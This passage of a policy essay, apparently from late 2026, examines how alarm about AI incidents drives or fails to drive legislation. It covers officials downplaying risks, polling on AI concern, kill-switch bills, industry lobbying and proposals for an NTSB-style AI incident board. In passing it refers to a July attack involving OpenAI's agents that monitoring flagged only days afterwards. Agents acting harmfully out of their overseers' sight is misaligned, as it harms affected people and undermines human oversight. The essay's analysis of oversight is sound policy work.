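Brito and Watkins expected officials with access to secrets to exaggerate threats. In the autumn of 2026, many of the most senior American officials played them down instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. WTVR reports that Clayton told a House committee he had a gut feeling that five outages in one week were a coincidence. A gut feeling is no easier to check than an exaggerated threat.

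Trump and Clayton had a serious argument against a slowdown. They believe it would let China overtake the United States, and that some risks would then grow. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. That reasoning would justify refusing a pause even if every reported incident were true. But it's a poor reason to refuse an investigation, since learning what an agent did wouldn't slow developers much.

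Kuran and Sunstein's point about reputations also applies to playing down alarm. Trump first suggested the name "Super Intelligence" to calm fears about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, and in October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" An official who could get into trouble for using that term may hesitate to report that the technology is dangerous. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but if it did, officials would simply seem less worried to outsiders.

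### Australia started with a confirmed breach

The Australian case began when Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its Medicare portal, before the public heard of the breach or Parliament held its hearing. Politicians could therefore argue about blame, but not about whether the breach had occurred. Because the government learned of it before the public did, the event doesn't fully meet Birkland's definition, and officials had more than a week to prepare what they would say.

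Parliament also obtained the government's own emails and messages, which exposed delays by officials as well as by OpenAI. The American inquiries had not made similar records public by early December. A law would still revive an older idea, compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI, which the Australian government consulted on in 2024 and set aside at the end of 2025. The breach later strengthened the case for legislation in 2027.

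### What polls can show

Americans were worried about AI long before July 2026. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, 38 per cent of about 11,000 adults said they were more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent, and it was still 50 per cent in June 2025, in a sample of 5,023.

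The rise in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, but these figures offer no other evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The question is also a poor measure of the fears discussed here, since someone could be "concerned" about homework, jobs or extinction. Gallup asked about the political choice more directly. In April and May 2025 it asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 80 per cent said yes. The question was about rules in general, so the result doesn't show support for any particular bill.

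Both polls came before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't measure its effect. Researchers could estimate it by comparing people who happened to answer the same survey just before and just after the news broke. But with 1,000 people in each group and opinion near 50 per cent, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a real rise of three points could easily look like chance. The effect of any one event in September would be even harder to measure, because Amodei's essay, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and the arguments in Congress all came within days of one another. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the 2026 incidents.

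An experiment avoids some of these problems, because researchers decide who sees what. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that alarming coverage can change what people say in a survey minutes later. It doesn't show how long the worry lasts, whether it changes anyone's vote, or how people respond to an actual incident.

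### Does alarm make bad laws, or the only laws?

Critics of alarm can point to the AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses the fear of an AI that nobody can stop, although the failure in July was in detection. An order to shut down OpenAI's agents would have been useful during the attack, but OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem only six days after the attack ended. Nobody outside the company knew whose agents they were, so the government would not have known where to send the order. Bill Gates told Politico that a kill switch was "not enough" and preferred continuous automatic monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Senator John Kennedy objected to letting any government control the switch.

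Critics also suspect large companies of using alarm to shape the rules. OpenAI published a blueprint in June that would turn several state AI laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also considering a draft that would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Hawley accused AI companies of seeking an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the regulations, and he rejected all of it.

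The bills only partly support this suspicion. The June House draft and the Kill Switch Act apply to companies with about $500 million or more in annual revenue, so they would burden the established developers and spare small competitors. A rule that every developer must hire an expensive auditor would have the opposite effect. The White House accord fits the suspicion better, because the largest companies promised to supervise themselves, which made it easier for Congress to wait.

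Those who defend alarm can reply that Congress rarely acts without it. Warner's 2024 bill had support from both parties and from industry but got no further than committee. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, but it didn't pass the Oil Pollution Act until August 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. People had spent years working on the arguments before the accident gave them a majority, so the law wasn't hasty.

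That 17-month delay is also a reason not to dismiss the alarm of 2026 as a failure after five months. Still, alarm has not been enough so far. A senator can stop a bill that has public sympathy by objecting to a quick vote, and the president, who can veto bills, prefers voluntary promises. Alarm is probably most useful when a well-prepared proposal already exists, so the work done in the quiet years before an incident matters more than it appears to.

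### A standing investigator

Governments would depend less on alarm if someone investigated every serious incident, whether or not it made the news. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI incident databases mostly collect cases the media have already reported. These databases are likely to miss incidents that have not alarmed anyone.

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Sen. Mark Warner modelled his voluntary AI reporting system on aviation's, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The comparison has limits because a report about a frontier model could come from only a few companies, which makes its source easier to guess than one pilot among thousands.

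The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation crashes. It can't regulate anyone, so it has no rules of its own to defend. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to do similar work on major cyber incidents, but it lacked the powers that make the NTSB effective.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress; independent since 1975 | Executive order; part of Homeland Security |
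| Members | Five full-time members, confirmed by the Senate | Officials and industry experts, part-time |
| Can it demand evidence? | Yes, by subpoena | No |
| What does it investigate? | All civil aviation accidents, and major accidents in other transport | Incidents that officials selected |
| Can people use its reports in lawsuits? | Not its conclusions about cause | No equivalent protection |

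The cyber board still did useful work. In an April 2024 report, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the Chinese intrusion into its email service the previous summer, and it criticised the company's security culture. But Biden had ordered the board to start with SolarWinds, the large Russian espionage campaign discovered in 2020, and it never reviewed that case. The board also existed at the president's pleasure, which made it especially vulnerable when its findings might embarrass the government. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

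An AI investigation board would need the power to preserve transcripts and demand them from companies, because in July outsiders saw those records only by invitation. It would also need staff who could run the model involved. Like the NTSB, it would have to rely for some expertise on the manufacturer's engineers, who have an interest in the result. Warner's July bill would create incident databases and an AI Risk Board at NIST, but NIST mostly writes standards and has little experience investigating uncooperative companies.

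Even a strong investigative board can't create the political will to act on its findings. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, and President Clinton announced tighter airport security eight days later. Kuran and Sunstein cite the case as an example of a cascade. The NTSB found that the centre fuel tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. It recommended changes to fuel tanks in December 1996, but the FAA did not issue its main rule to make the vapour in them less flammable until July 2008.
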